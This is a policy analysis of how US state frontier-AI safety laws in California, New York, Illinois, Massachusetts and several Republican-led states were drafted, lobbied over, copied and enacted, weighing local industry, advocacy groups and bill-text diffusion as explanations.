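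Prominent Democrats in Congress joined the opposition. The New Republic's *The States Leading the Way on Regulating AI* reports that eight members of California's delegation asked Newsom for a veto, arguing that the bill focused on hypothetical risks and neglected present harms such as misinformation and discrimination. Three of them, Zoe Lofgren, Anna Eshoo and Ro Khanna, represented parts of Silicon Valley, and Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* points out that Google was a major donor to all three. Nancy Pelosi, who represents San Francisco, opposed the bill separately. But the letter's other five signers represented other parts of California, so local industry explains the letter at most in part.

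### The veto

Newsom had the bill for a month. Opponents hired lobbying firms, some of whose principals had ties to him, according to *Gavin Newsom and Silicon Valley quash AI safety effort* (2024). Transformer, a newsletter sharply critical of the veto, names one of them as Jason Kinney, a Newsom confidant whom Andreessen Horowitz had hired. The investor Ron Conway, another opponent, had given $200,000 to help Newsom survive a recall election in 2021, according to Astral Codex Ten, a blog that gave the supporters' account. These ties show that opponents had access that the researchers at Wiener's dinners lacked, though they don't prove that lobbying decided the matter.

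Newsom's own remarks are better evidence. On 17 September he spoke at a conference held by the software company Salesforce, whose chief executive, Marc Benioff, is godfather to Newsom's eldest child. "We dominate this space, and I don't want to lose that," he said, according to Bloomberg's *Newsom Says He's Concerned About 'Chilling Effect' of AI Bill* (2024). Los Angeles Times' *Careful not to stifle innovation, Newsom hesitates on major tech bills* (2024) reports that he also said at the event that he felt a deep responsibility to address the more extreme concerns about AI.

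Newsom's official reasons for the veto were different. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) began by noting that California was home to most of the leading AI companies, but did not claim that the bill would drive them away. He objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, which might give the public a false sense of security because smaller, specialised ones could be just as dangerous. He also objected that it applied strict standards to basic functions as well as critical decisions, because it ignored how people used a model. He wrote that any rules had to be based on empirical evidence. He thought the subject was within a state's competence, and that a California-only approach might be justified if Congress failed to act.

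SB 53, which Newsom signed a year later, casts doubt on some of these reasons. It also applies only to the largest models, and it reserves its heavier duties for the largest companies. Those duties depend no more than SB 1047's did on whether a model makes critical decisions or handles sensitive data. If the focus on the largest models had been the decisive objection, Newsom should have vetoed SB 53 too. His demand for evidence is more believable, because he commissioned an expert report and waited for it. But the most obvious differences between the bills are that SB 53 burdens developers less and that the largest labs did not openly fight it. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, noted that observers saw lobbying by technology and venture capital firms, along with the opposition from Congress, as key to the veto.

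### SB 53

Newsom's experts came from the same small community as the supporters and opponents of SB 1047. The working group's leaders were Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of UC Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the California Supreme Court. Li had publicly opposed the bill, and her AI startup, World Labs, had raised $230 million, according to Fortune (2024). Andreessen Horowitz was one of its backers. Cuéllar has since agreed to join Anthropic as its chief global affairs officer. Wiener described the group as two opponents of SB 1047 and one person more sympathetic to it, but he praised its work.

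The group's report recommended an approach its leaders called "trust but verify", in which companies would disclose how they managed risk and outsiders would have some means of checking. Wiener had already introduced SB 53 with what he considered the two least controversial parts of SB 1047, the whistleblower protections and the public computing cluster. In July 2025 he added transparency rules based on the report. He gave up liability, which he told Frazier and Rozenshtein "didn't fly". He explained that a developer with no safety policy could comply by saying so, though he expected embarrassment to deter the labs.

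Anthropic (2025) endorsed SB 53 on 8 September, three weeks before Newsom signed it. The company said the bill would formalise what it and several rivals already did, and would stop competitors from gaining an advantage by disclosing less. It preferred a federal law but did not want to wait for one. It also wanted developers to disclose more detail about their tests than the bill required. As the table above shows, SB 53 was more lenient on liability than the compromise Anthropic had offered to support in 2024. A regulated company may endorse a bill both because it is concerned about safety and because compliance would cost it little.

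The other labs moved from opposition towards acceptance. In August 2025, OpenAI (2025) asked Newsom to treat a developer as compliant if it had signed a safety agreement with a federal agency or joined the European Union's code of practice for AI. The company reminded him that AI was adding billions to the state's budget. It got part of what it wanted, since SB 53 allows a federal route for reporting incidents but not a general exemption. After Newsom signed the bill, OpenAI welcomed the path towards harmony with federal rules and Meta called the law a positive step, though Lima-Strong notes that neither had openly championed it. OpenAI had also subpoenaed Nathan Calvin, a lawyer at the advocacy group Encode who had worked on the bill, for all documents about SB 53.

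Trade associations kept opposing the bill after their members had stopped. Lima-Strong reports that the Computer & Communications Industry Association and the Chamber of Progress, which count some of the labs as members, urged a veto. Collin McCune, Andreessen Horowitz's head of government affairs, found some thoughtful provisions for startups but thought the state should not regulate how companies develop AI. Newsom had been anxious to protect the industry in 2024, but he signed SB 53 and treated the industry's presence in California as a reason to act. In *Governor Newsom's SB-53 Signing Message* (2025), he argued that California's position as a technology leader gave it a unique opportunity to provide a blueprint for policy beyond its borders.

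California's record is therefore strong evidence that local industry affects each stage of legislation differently. People in and around the labs persuaded Wiener to write a bill. Companies and investors helped to defeat the strict version, SB 1047, and much of the lighter version resembled one lab's earlier proposals. A Democratic governor with no local AI industry to protect might have signed SB 1047, but the bill would also have been less likely to reach him.

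### The RAISE Act

The connection between local industry and the legislation is much looser in New York than in San Francisco. Alex Bores, the Democratic Assembly member who sponsored the RAISE Act, has a master's degree in computer science and worked for the data-analysis company Palantir before his election in 2022, so he didn't need constituents from an AI lab to explain the technology to him. His district, which covers much of the Upper East Side and Midtown in Manhattan, had no equivalent of the community around Wiener. His Senate co-sponsor, Andrew Gounardes, represents part of Brooklyn. Local industry may have contributed indirectly, if New York's large technology and business sector makes careers like Bores' more common.

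The act that legislators passed in June 2025 was stricter in one respect than both SB 53 and the Michigan bill. It would have barred a large developer from deploying a model that created an unreasonable risk of more than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage, according to *The State of State AI Law* (Phillips-Robins and Singer, 2025). It covered developers that had spent at least $100 million on training. Stateline's *California, New York could become first states to enact laws* reports that NetChoice, a trade association whose members include Amazon, Google and Meta, asked Hochul that month to veto the act. NetChoice's director of policy, Patrick Hedger, wrote that the act would harm innovation and competitiveness without making the public much safer.

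The amendments that Hochul required, which followed California's law, removed the ban on risky deployments. They replaced the test of spending on training with a test of annual revenue, and cut the maximum fines to a tenth of their original level: $1 million instead of $10 million for a developer's first violation, and $3 million instead of $30 million after that. Not every change favoured the companies, since the amendments also lowered the threshold for catastrophic harm from 100 people to 50 and created an office in the state's Department of Financial Services to oversee developers. OpenAI and Anthropic said they supported the result, but repeated that they wanted a federal law.

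The pressure on New York came largely from companies outside the state. NetChoice is based in Washington, D.C., and Google and Meta are based in California. Senior figures at Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI helped fund a super PAC (a political committee that can spend unlimited sums on elections) with more than $100 million. In November 2025 it chose Bores, by then a candidate for Congress, as its first target. Companies can evidently lobby against a frontier bill wherever a legislator introduces one, which weakens the claim that a strict bill fails because the industry is local. But California's companies could also threaten the state's economy, and they had known its governor for a long time.

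### Is New York an industry home?

Job postings are one way to compare the two states' AI industries without deciding which offices and investors to count. California had 15.7% of US AI job postings in 2024, Texas 8.8% and New York 5.8%, according to the Stanford AI Index figures in the Office of the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California’s world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (2025). New York also has about 5.8% of the US population, so by this measure its share of AI work is proportionate to its size. California's share is considerably larger than its share of the population, which is under 12%. Bay Area companies alone received over half of the world's venture capital for AI startups that year.

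Many of the postings must have been for jobs that use AI, in banks or hospitals for instance, and a statewide total doesn't show how concentrated technology workers are in New York City. Even with these limits, the figures make it hard to put New York in the same class as California. New York has a large AI sector because it has a large economy, and the same is true of several states with no frontier law.

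### Does a lab's home state have special power over it?

Frontier laws apply to companies that do business in a state, wherever they have their headquarters, so any other state could pass one. Wiener told Piper that a developer could "be in Miami" and would still have to comply with SB 1047 unless it was prepared to "disconnect from California". SB 53 rests on the same principle. The RAISE Act applies to frontier models that companies develop, deploy or operate in New York, even in part. No frontier lab had its headquarters there when Hochul signed the act, but it binds all the large ones that sell there.

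OpenAI's letter against SB 1047 quoted Lofgren's warning that companies might incorporate in other states or decline to release models in California. Moving the company would not have avoided the bill. Withholding the model would have, but the company would have lost access to a market of about 39 million people. A state's leverage over developers therefore comes mostly from how many customers live there. This helps explain why companies take laws in California and New York seriously, but it doesn't fully explain why the bills began in those two states, since Texas and Florida both have more people than New York.

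The dormant commerce clause limits a state's reach over companies elsewhere. Under this doctrine, the Supreme Court reads Congress's constitutional power over interstate commerce as an implied restriction on the states. In 2023, however, the Court upheld a California ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, even though almost all the farms were in other states, and rejected the argument that a law is invalid merely because it has large effects elsewhere. Rozenshtein told Wiener that he saw no legal bar to what California was doing but questioned whether it was a sensible division of labour. He thought a new frontier model affects people in Minnesota, where he teaches, as much as it affects Californians, and that it was almost an accident that the developers had chosen California. Frazier noted that California objects when other states try to apply their abortion laws to its residents.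 Wiener replied that imprisoning someone for helping with an abortion was very different from setting rules for companies that do business in the state.

A defender of the leverage mechanism can still argue that enforcement is easier at home. A company's home courts can hear almost any claim against it, while courts in other states can generally hear only claims connected with its business there. This difference may matter little for frontier laws, since selling access to a model in a state creates such a connection. Location probably matters more for gathering evidence. Most of the people who would know that a lab had ignored its own safety framework work in California, so investigators there can question them without help from another state's courts. SB 53's whistleblower protection is also more useful in California than it would be in a state with few lab employees.

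Political standing is harder to measure. California's legislators can say that they know the companies and want the industry to prosper because the state's budget depends on it. Newsom relied on that standing in his signing message, and OpenAI acknowledged it when it urged California to create a model for other states to follow. A legislator from a state without labs is easier to accuse of regulating something he doesn't understand and has no stake in. But California's dependence on the industry also gives the companies leverage over the state. OpenAI could warn Newsom about losing engineers and revenue, which would have meant little to a governor whose state had neither to lose.

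## The case that advocates, expert legislators and copying explain the pattern

The diffusion explanation starts with the people who write frontier bills and the legislators willing to file them. It holds that legislators in other states then copy text that has already withstood industry opposition. If so, frontier bills should appear wherever advocacy organisations campaign, including in Republican states and states without labs, and later bills should share wording with earlier ones. Both predictions hold. It is harder to show that the organisations caused the bills, or that the bills could have started anywhere other than California.

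### The organisations behind the bills

In California, an outside organisation can be a bill's official sponsor, which usually means it helped draft the bill and lobbies for it. The legislator who files the bill is called the author. The advocacy group Encode co-sponsored both of Wiener's bills, SB 1047 and SB 53. Its partners on SB 1047 were the Center for AI Safety Action Fund (the Center for AI Safety's lobbying arm) and Economic Security California Action (an economic policy group). For SB 53, the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July 2025 analysis lists Encode, Economic Security California Action and a newer group, Secure AI Project. *Secure AI Project*, a profile by the career advice non-profit 80,000 Hours, describes the group as focused on state laws that would make the largest developers more open about severe risks.

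| Bill | Organisations | Known role |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 | Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Encode, Economic Security California Action | Official co-sponsors |
| California SB 53 | Encode, Secure AI Project, Economic Security California Action | Official co-sponsors |
| New York RAISE Act | Encode | Campaigned for passage |
| Illinois SB 315 | Encode | Lobbied for the outside audit |
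| Utah HB 286 | Encode, Secure AI Project | Lobbyists, a poll, a donation to the bill's author |
| Nebraska LB 1083 | Encode, Secure AI Project | Lobbyists from a shared law firm |
| Tennessee HB 1898 | Encode, Secure AI Project | Lobbyists, a poll, a local campaign group |

Most of the evidence on the three Republican-led states comes from *Red-state AI regulation push has links to the Left* (2026), an article in the conservative Washington Examiner that drew on public records. In Nebraska, Encode and Secure AI Project hired the same law firm within days of each other in early January 2026, and a Republican filed the bill on 15 January. The two groups had spent nearly $50,000 on lobbying there by mid-March. In Utah, Encode gave $10,000 to the campaign of Doug Fiefia, a Republican who once worked at Google, days before he filed HB 286. In Tennessee, the groups registered lobbyists before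 two Republicans filed a similar bill.

This timing suggests that the groups knew the bills were coming and probably contributed to them, but it doesn't show who approached whom. Secure AI Project told the newspaper that elected officials often contact it first. Utah Policy's *Rep. Doug Fiefia introduces legislation to protect children and public* reports that AI experts and child safety groups gave extensive input on HB 286. It also quotes a Secure AI Project analyst praising Fiefia, but it doesn't identify the drafters.

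The groups also try to show legislators that voters want these bills. They commissioned a poll in Utah in which more than 90% of voters supported every part of HB 286 and 61% opposed Trump's order against state AI laws, according to Deseret News (2026). Encode then used the results in a mass texting campaign. Most people will endorse a safety rule when a pollster describes it, so the poll is weak evidence of how many Utahns would have asked for the bill. It may still have reassured a Republican legislator who was about to defy Trump.

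### Who pays, and where they are

If the advocates and their donors are part of the Bay Area technology world, the spread of these bills is partly an effect of the local industry. Some of the money comes from technology fortunes. Revanur, Encode's founder, said in 2023 that her group's main funders were the philanthropies of eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, according to the Washington Examiner. Secure AI Project doesn't disclose its donors, but its head, Nick Beckstead, spent seven years at Open Philanthropy, the grantmaker of Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. Secure AI Project's policy director also worked there.

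Encode's other listed funders include the Heising-Simons Foundation, the Future of Life Institute, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and the Archewell Foundation. Encode refuses money from corporations and from executives at top AI companies. Of the ten staff members on its website, seven are in Washington, D.C., and one each is in San Francisco, Sacramento and Boston. The Center for AI Safety is closer to the labs, as the previous section described.

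The industry's location therefore helped produce the advocates, but they don't represent its interests. People who made money or learned about AI in Silicon Valley funded or staffed campaigns that many AI companies resisted. Advocacy groups can also send lobbyists to capitals far from the main cluster of labs, such as Lincoln or Nashville, and this is the main thing diffusion adds to the industry explanation.

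The Washington Examiner sees a party effect instead, noting that Omidyar and Moskovitz are prominent donors to liberal or Democratic causes and that several Encode employees have worked for Democrats or left-leaning groups. Encode calls itself nonpartisan and has promoted Republicans such as Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee. Its staff may well lean left, but Encode also hired lobbyists in Nebraska, which it would have had little reason to do if it cared only about helping Democrats.

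### How much the legislators' expertise matters

A legislator's technical training helps explain New York's bill better than California's. Bores, a computer scientist before he was a legislator, could judge for himself which objections to SB 1047 had merit. He showed an early draft of the RAISE Act to MIT Technology Review, which reported that he hoped to address many of the concerns that had blocked the California bill. New York's first frontier bill was thus a response to California's failed one.

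Wiener, by contrast, is a lawyer who relied on other people's expertise. Both he and Bores were willing to put political effort into a subject that few voters had raised. An expert legislator is useful to advocates because he can defend a technical bill in committee without them, but the Californian case shows that advocates don't need an expert if the legislator is well advised.

Legislators also use laws passed elsewhere to argue for their own bills. On 29 September 2025, the day Newsom signed SB 53, Gounardes and Bores (2025) cited California's law as proof that safeguards on advanced AI were possible and called on New York to act. Hochul had not yet decided on the RAISE Act.

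### Massachusetts copies California

The clearest case of copying is in Massachusetts. Senator Barry Finegold filed his first frontier bill on 17 January 2025, eight months before SB 53 became law. Like SB 1047, it tied fines to the cost of training a model, setting them at 5% to 15% of that cost, according to BillTrack50. On 8 October 2025, nine days after Newsom signed SB 53, a Senate committee filed a replacement, S 2630, the Massachusetts Senate's *An Act promoting economic development with emerging artificial intelligence models and safety* (2025). The new text has little in common with Finegold's fines, but it gives the new chapter of state law the same title as California's act, and its plan for a public computing cluster renames CalCompute as MassCompute.

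The Massachusetts bill contains mistakes left over from copying California's law. California's legislators put the whistleblower rules in a separate legal code from the other frontier rules, so they had to define catastrophic risk in each place. The Massachusetts drafters put everything in one chapter but kept both definitions. They also allowed employees to use "the hotline described in this section", although the section describes no hotline.

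The table compares the definition of catastrophic risk in an early draft of SB 53 with the final version. Massachusetts and New York use the final version word for word, apart from details such as whether to write numbers as words.

| Part of the definition | SB 53 in July 2025 | SB 53 as enacted, Massachusetts S 2630 and New York's 2026 amendment |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths or serious injuries | More than 100 people | More than 50 people |
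| Financial harm | Over $1 billion in damage to rights in money or property | Over $1 billion in damage to, or loss of, property |
| Event | One incident, scheme or course of conduct | One incident |
| Weapons | Expert-level help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons | Same |
| Cyberattacks | The model conducts or assists in one | The model carries one out without meaningful human oversight |
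| Other crimes | Extortion, theft or a serious or violent felony, with limited human involvement | Murder, assault, extortion or theft, without meaningful human oversight |
| Loss of control | The model evades its developer or user | Same |

Illinois has a virtually identical definition, according to Davis Wright Tremaine. All these versions also exclude harm from already public information, harm from lawful federal activity, and harm involving other software if the model did not materially contribute to the harm.

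Legislators could have arrived at similar duties without copying, because the duties have a common source in company practice. When Wiener expanded SB 53 in July 2025, Encode (2025) said the bill would turn voluntary commitments by Meta, Google, OpenAI and Anthropic into law. But company practice cannot explain why three legislatures chose the same exclusions in the same order.

Massachusetts also copied California's compromises. A September 2025 analysis by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection lists the concessions Wiener made late in the session. He cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, exempted false statements that a company made reasonably and in good faith, and dropped contractors from the whistleblower protection. For models used only internally, he let developers report the risks to the state in confidence instead of publishing them.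 All four concessions are in S 2630, so Finegold's colleagues received a bill that already included compromises with companies that had not yet needed to lobby them.

### New York replaces its own text

New York adopted the same language after its legislature had already passed its own bill. When Hochul signed the RAISE Act, she objected in a memorandum that it placed broad duties on developers "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). To fix this, she turned to California's more detailed wording. The Senate passed the resulting amendment, S 8828, by 58 to 1 in January 2026, and she signed it on 27 March, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

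New York legislators kept some of their own work, including the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, as MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* points out. The amendment published by the New York State Senate also bars large developers from operating a frontier model in the state unless they file an ownership statement and pay a share of the new oversight office's costs. The copied passages contain small changes too. New York requires a developer to describe "in detail" how it "handles" each risk-management topic, whereas Massachusetts, following California, would have it describe how it "approaches" each one.

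New York's amendment is strong evidence of copying but weaker evidence for the diffusion explanation as a whole. Advocates had wanted the legislature's stricter bill, but the governor, facing industry pressure, chose California's text instead. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* notes that she also gave developers until January 2027 to comply. Copying can help companies as well as advocates, depending on which text is available to copy.

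### Copies that become stricter

Illinois drew on both earlier laws. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* identifies California's law as a model for SB 315, but the 72-hour deadline, the scale of fines and the ownership statement match New York's. Encode explains in *Our values and priorities* that industry lobbied to remove the outside audit from California's bill, "so we lobbied to restore it in Illinois". This is the best evidence that advocates do more than pass finished laws from state to state. They also take provisions that were defeated in one state and try again where the opposition may be weaker.

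The same has begun to happen in Massachusetts. An amendment in the Massachusetts Senate (2026) added an annual audit and a public risk report at least every 180 days to the Californian text. It would also require outsiders to evaluate a developer's models for each type of catastrophic risk at least every 120 days. The Senate attached AI rules to an economic development package it passed in July, according to Daily Hampshire Gazette's *Senators pad $575 million economic development bill* (2026). The House version contains no frontier provisions (Mendelsohn, 2026, *Massachusetts might become the first US state to require independent AI evals*), and the two chambers had not agreed on a final text by early December.

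Botero and Zweifel-Keegan call this pattern a "Sacramento effect with local flavor". They find that, unlike S 2630, most frontier bills in 2026 added to the enacted text. Two Illinois bills, for example, would have exempted safety incident reports from the state's freedom of information law. Michigan's HB 4668 is closer to the original RAISE Act but adds an outside audit. A bill's text can therefore keep spreading after its home state has abandoned it.

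### Measuring borrowed language

*Using AI to Make Sense of AI Policy* (Pham, Radiya-Dixit and colleagues, 2025), a joint project of the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and Brown University, is the largest attempt to measure copying among AI bills. It covers 1,804 bills on AI and automated decisions introduced between January 2023 and mid-April 2025, 1,564 in the states and 240 in Congress. It compares each bill, sentence by sentence, with three model bills, which are templates that organisations write for legislators to adapt. One came from the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights Under Law, one reportedly from the human resources software company Workday, and one from the American Legislative Exchange Council (ALEC), a conservative network of state legislators.

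Their software scored how closely two sentences matched, allowing for small insertions and deletions. A bill counted as highly similar to a template if at least ten of the template's sentences, each at least ten words long, had a match of 80% or better in the bill. Twelve bills met this test for the Lawyers' Committee template, nine for Workday's and four for ALEC's. That is at most 25 different bills, or 1.4% of the total. Copying in general could be more common, because Pham and colleagues did not compare all the bills with one another, and a bill can borrow an idea without its wording.

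Pham and colleagues also sorted the bills by subject, using topic modelling, a statistical method that finds groups of words that tend to occur together. This produced 12 topics, which they combined by hand into seven clusters. The largest were synthetic content, with 542 bills, and AI task forces, with 531. The others were education, consumer protection, health, law enforcement and social media. No cluster was for frontier bills. Vermont's H 341, which is partly a frontier bill, appears as an example of consumer protection.

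The absence of a cluster does not count against copying among frontier bills, because there were too few of them for the method to give them their own topic and none of the three templates concerned catastrophic risk. The data also end before Wiener added the transparency rules that other states later copied. S 2630 and New York's amendment would easily count as highly similar to California's law under the study's test. Copying is unusually common among the few frontier bills, at least compared with the rate at which AI bills in general follow these three templates.

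The Workday template is a useful comparison because a company wrote it. The number of similar bills fell from five in 2024 to one in early 2025, after journalists reported where the language came from and opponents campaigned against it. Pham and colleagues think the publicity may have contributed. Publicity about the safety groups' role in Republican states could have a similar effect.

### Contagion or a common standard

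Critics of state AI laws accept that the bills spread by copying and see this as a danger. R Street's *AI Policy Contagion* describes the worst state proposals as "proving contagious" and cites New York's decision to follow California on frontier labs as one example. It argues that federal officials should handle weapons and other geopolitical risks because they have better information and the necessary security clearances. It also accuses legislators in other states of attaching child safety rules to frontier bills to get around Trump's executive order. Pluribus News' *AI bills fuse existential threat with child safety* describes the combined bills simply as attempts to guard against both large cyberattacks and harm to minors.

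R Street objects more generally that states copy laws before anyone knows whether they work. Its best example comes from outside frontier AI, a California law requiring large online platforms to label AI-generated content. Newsom asked legislators to fix the law before it took effect, but by then the idea had reached New York, Florida and Virginia. A mistake in SB 53 could spread in the same way, and the missing hotline in Massachusetts is a minor example. But R Street doesn't object to all copying. It recommends ALEC's model bills and welcomes the spread of "right to compute" laws, which limit AI regulation, from Montana to other legislatures.

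Supporters reply that shared text protects companies from the conflicting rules that R Street fears. OpenAI argues in *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* that matching laws in California, New York and Illinois can create a national standard in practice, which it calls "reverse federalism", but warns that further additions could produce a patchwork. Soon afterward, it told Massachusetts legislators that their stricter rules would cause confusion, according to Ryan (2026) in *OpenAI Warns of Confusion as Massachusetts Readies Crackdown*. Supporters also have a legal reason to favor uniformity, since MultiState suggests that aligned laws may better withstand federal preemption.

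On the three enacted laws, the supporters have the stronger argument. A developer can use one set of definitions and much the same safety framework in all three states, and can meet the different incident deadlines by following the shortest. It must still deal with three agencies and pay for an audit that only Illinois requires. The supporters' argument weakens with each state that adds to the text, and advocates who hope to restore lost provisions have good reason to keep adding. Companies want other states to go no further than California, while Encode wants to build on each new law with further demands.

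### The first state

Copying cannot explain SB 1047, because in 2023 there was no state frontier law or bill to copy. Advocates help explain how the idea became a detailed bill, but Wiener first heard it from people who worked in AI and lived near him. The diffusion explanation therefore depends on the industry explanation to account for where the idea came from.

In its account of SB 53, Encode says it hoped that success "in the home state of the largest tech companies" would have a "flywheel effect" on later legislation. It campaigned in California partly because the labs were there. Advocates have limited money, so they choose the places where a victory would be most visible or most likely. Their strategy might therefore explain the link between local labs and frontier bills as much as anything the companies did.

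Diffusion is also better at explaining why bills are filed than why they pass. Encode and Secure AI Project brought similar proposals, professional lobbyists and favourable polls to Utah, Nebraska and Tennessee. Legislators in all three states filed bills, but none of those bills has become law.

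## Frontier bills in Democratic-led states without frontier labs

Illinois, Connecticut, Massachusetts and Virginia have Democratic trifectas but no frontier lab headquarters. Vermont has no lab either, and it has a Democratic legislature and a Republican governor. Party control in these states is roughly the same as in California, but they have no labs, so they are a better test of the industry explanation than California is.

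If party is the deciding factor, Democrats in these states should file and pass frontier bills about as readily as Democrats in California, over Republican objections, and this should be hardest in Vermont. If local industry is the deciding factor, legislators should file few such bills, since hardly anyone from a lab lives in their districts to raise the subject. But any bill that did advance should be stricter than California's, because no local lab could threaten to leave. If diffusion is the explanation, bills should come after California's, borrow from it, and succeed or fail depending on the sponsor and the lobbying.

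### Illinois before SB 315

Illinois had a frontier bill before New York did. Daniel Didech, a Democratic representative from the suburbs north of Chicago, introduced HB 3506 on 18 February 2025, about two weeks before the RAISE Act reached the New York Assembly and five weeks before it reached the state's Senate. Senator Finegold introduced his first bill in Massachusetts a month before Didech's. Both bills followed the long public fight over SB 1047, so neither sponsor needed a lab nearby to learn that such a bill was possible.

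Didech's bill, *HB3506* (Illinois General Assembly, 2025), would have required developers to publish a safety protocol, issue a risk assessment at least every 90 days and hire an outside auditor every year. The Illinois Chamber of Commerce opposed it, citing problems with compliance and trade secrets. A House committee approved the bill 7 to 4, but the full House never voted on it.

In 2026, Illinois legislators had several rival bills to choose from. Senator Mary Edly-Allen, a Democrat from the same suburbs as Didech, filed two of them. The companies took opposing positions on the bills.

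| Bill | Sponsor | Main provisions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| HB 3506 (2025) | Didech | Safety protocol, frequent risk reports, yearly outside audit | No House vote |
| SB 3261 (2026), with HB 4705 as a House counterpart | Edly-Allen; Didech | Public safety and child protection plan, incident reports, outside audit | Edly-Allen switched to SB 315 |
| SB 3312 (2026) | Edly-Allen | Published safety framework, incident reports to the state's emergency management agency | Stalled in the Senate, 22 May 2026 |
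| SB 3444 (2026) | Bill Cunningham, Democrat | Safety protocol, protection from liability for catastrophes | Not law |
| SB 315 (rewritten May 2026) | Edly-Allen | Published framework, incident reports, outside audit from 2028 | Law, 6 July 2026 |

SB 3444 was OpenAI's initiative, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). A developer would have had to publish its safety rules and a transparency report, and could satisfy the bill by accepting the European Union's requirements or signing an agreement with a federal agency. In return, it would have been liable for a catastrophe only if it caused the harm intentionally or recklessly. Anat Lior, a law professor at Drexel University, says in *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground* (Munis, 2026) that liability for highly dangerous activities does not typically depend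 on state of mind. Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" and backed SB 3261, which would also have made developers liable if a model seriously harmed a child.

### How SB 315 became law

Digital Policy Alert's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB 315) including cybersecurity regulation* records that the original text of SB 315, from January 2025, made a technical change to a law on predatory lending. Illinois leaders often keep such shell bills in reserve and fill them later. On 11 May 2026, Edly-Allen filed the amendment that turned SB 315 into a frontier bill, so dating the frontier proposal by its bill number would place it about sixteen months too early.

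The new text came out of negotiations with OpenAI and Anthropic, which had both hired lobbyists in Springfield, the state capital. In *Behind the scenes of Illinois' AI regulatory negotiations* (Moore, 2026), Edly-Allen said she had changed bills because of "recommendations and red lines" that emerged in those talks. The new text has the same title and state agency as SB 3312, plus the outside audit from the other bills. It leaves out the liability protection OpenAI wanted and the child protection plan Anthropic wanted.

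The Senate passed the bill on 21 May by 52 to 5, and the House passed it on 27 May by 110 to 0, sixteen days after Edly-Allen filed the amendment. Democrats held 40 of the 59 Senate seats and 78 of the 118 House seats, so at least 12 Republican senators and 32 Republican representatives must have voted yes. The Republican leaders of both chambers became co-sponsors. However, LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026) shows that seven of the eight Republican senators who co-sponsored the bill signed on only after the Senate had passed it, so their co-sponsorship did not help it through that chamber.

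The exception was Sue Rezin, who had her own bill to make companies liable for dangerous advice from chatbots. John Curran, the Republican leader in the Senate, was doubtful at first and complained in committee that nothing in the text would stop his next-door neighbour from doing the audits. Later amendments set out who could serve as an auditor, and the committee approved one of them by 13 to 0, with Curran in favour. Senate Republicans, Anthropic, the emergency management agency and Secure AI Project had all asked for some of these changes, according to *Bill regulating powerful AI models advances* (Schweikert, 2026).

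Democrats still used their majority's control of the agenda to get SB 315 to the floor in time, where it had more votes than it needed. The bill was one of eight in a package from Senate Democrats, who had held two long hearings on nearly four dozen proposals. The House voted 66 to 29 to suspend a procedural rule the day before a committee took up the bill. The 29 were probably Republicans, but none of them voted against the bill itself two days later.

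The remaining opposition came from trade groups and concerned the audits. TechNet, an association of technology executives, objected that private auditors would have to make subjective judgements without a national standard. Jeremy Kudon of the American Innovators Network, a coalition of startups and small AI companies, said audits would use up money that startups needed. That objection is weak for now, because only developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an auditor. He argued more persuasively that AI companies are growing so quickly that the threshold may soon cover many more.

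Didech told Capitol News Illinois (*Illinois lawmakers pass landmark AI accountability bill*) that legislators had checked whether anyone could do the work. They found that the big accounting firms and a growing number of small specialist firms could, and they kept the requirement.

### What the auditors will check

The audits begin on 1 January 2028 or 90 days after a company first counts as a large developer, whichever is later. According to Greenberg Traurig's *Illinois Enacts Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026), the auditor must have expertise in frontier model safety and no financial conflict of interest. The auditor reports on the company's internal controls and on whether it has substantially complied with the act. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must publish a summary and a redacted version, and send both to the emergency management agency and the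 attorney general.

An auditor in Illinois will therefore check whether a developer has kept its promises, not whether its model is safe enough to release, so a developer with a weak framework could pass. Still, neither California nor New York requires anyone outside the company to check the company's claims. All three states let developers comply through an equivalent federal standard, but Davis Wright Tremaine points out that Illinois accepts one only if it requires audits at least as rigorous as the state's own.

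This partly supports the industry explanation's prediction about strictness. Illinois, the only one of the three states without a large AI industry to protect, kept the audit provision that the other two had dropped. Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill as legislators had passed it, whereas Hochul had insisted on rewriting New York's. But the labs were also involved in Illinois, and the audit provision survived with their consent.

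### Why OpenAI supported the bill

OpenAI had opposed SB 1047 and lobbied to soften the laws that followed. In April 2026 it was still backing its own liability bill in Illinois, but on 13 May it endorsed SB 315, including the bill's audit provisions. Nathan Calvin of Encode, whom OpenAI had subpoenaed the year before, said he would have expected the company to push to remove the audits. He thought Illinois looked like a "deliberate reset" after a haphazard start.

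Chris Lehane, OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, explained the strategy in Politico's *Inside the next phase of OpenAI's political strategy*. With Congress deadlocked, the company turned to "reverse federalism", in which matching laws in several big states take the place of a national law. Lehane took the idea from data privacy, where technology lobbyists had secured near-identical laws in many states. He also said strong safety rules might help reverse the public's growing hostility to AI.

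The next stage of the strategy would end the states' role. OpenAI published a plan for federal legislation on 3 June, a week after the House vote in Illinois. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises the plan's first proposal as writing the laws of California, New York and Illinois into federal law and then preempting the states. A company with that aim has reason to accept an audit rule in Illinois. The rule costs a large developer little compared with new liability, which SB 315 does not create, and it makes the package look serious enough for Congress to adopt.

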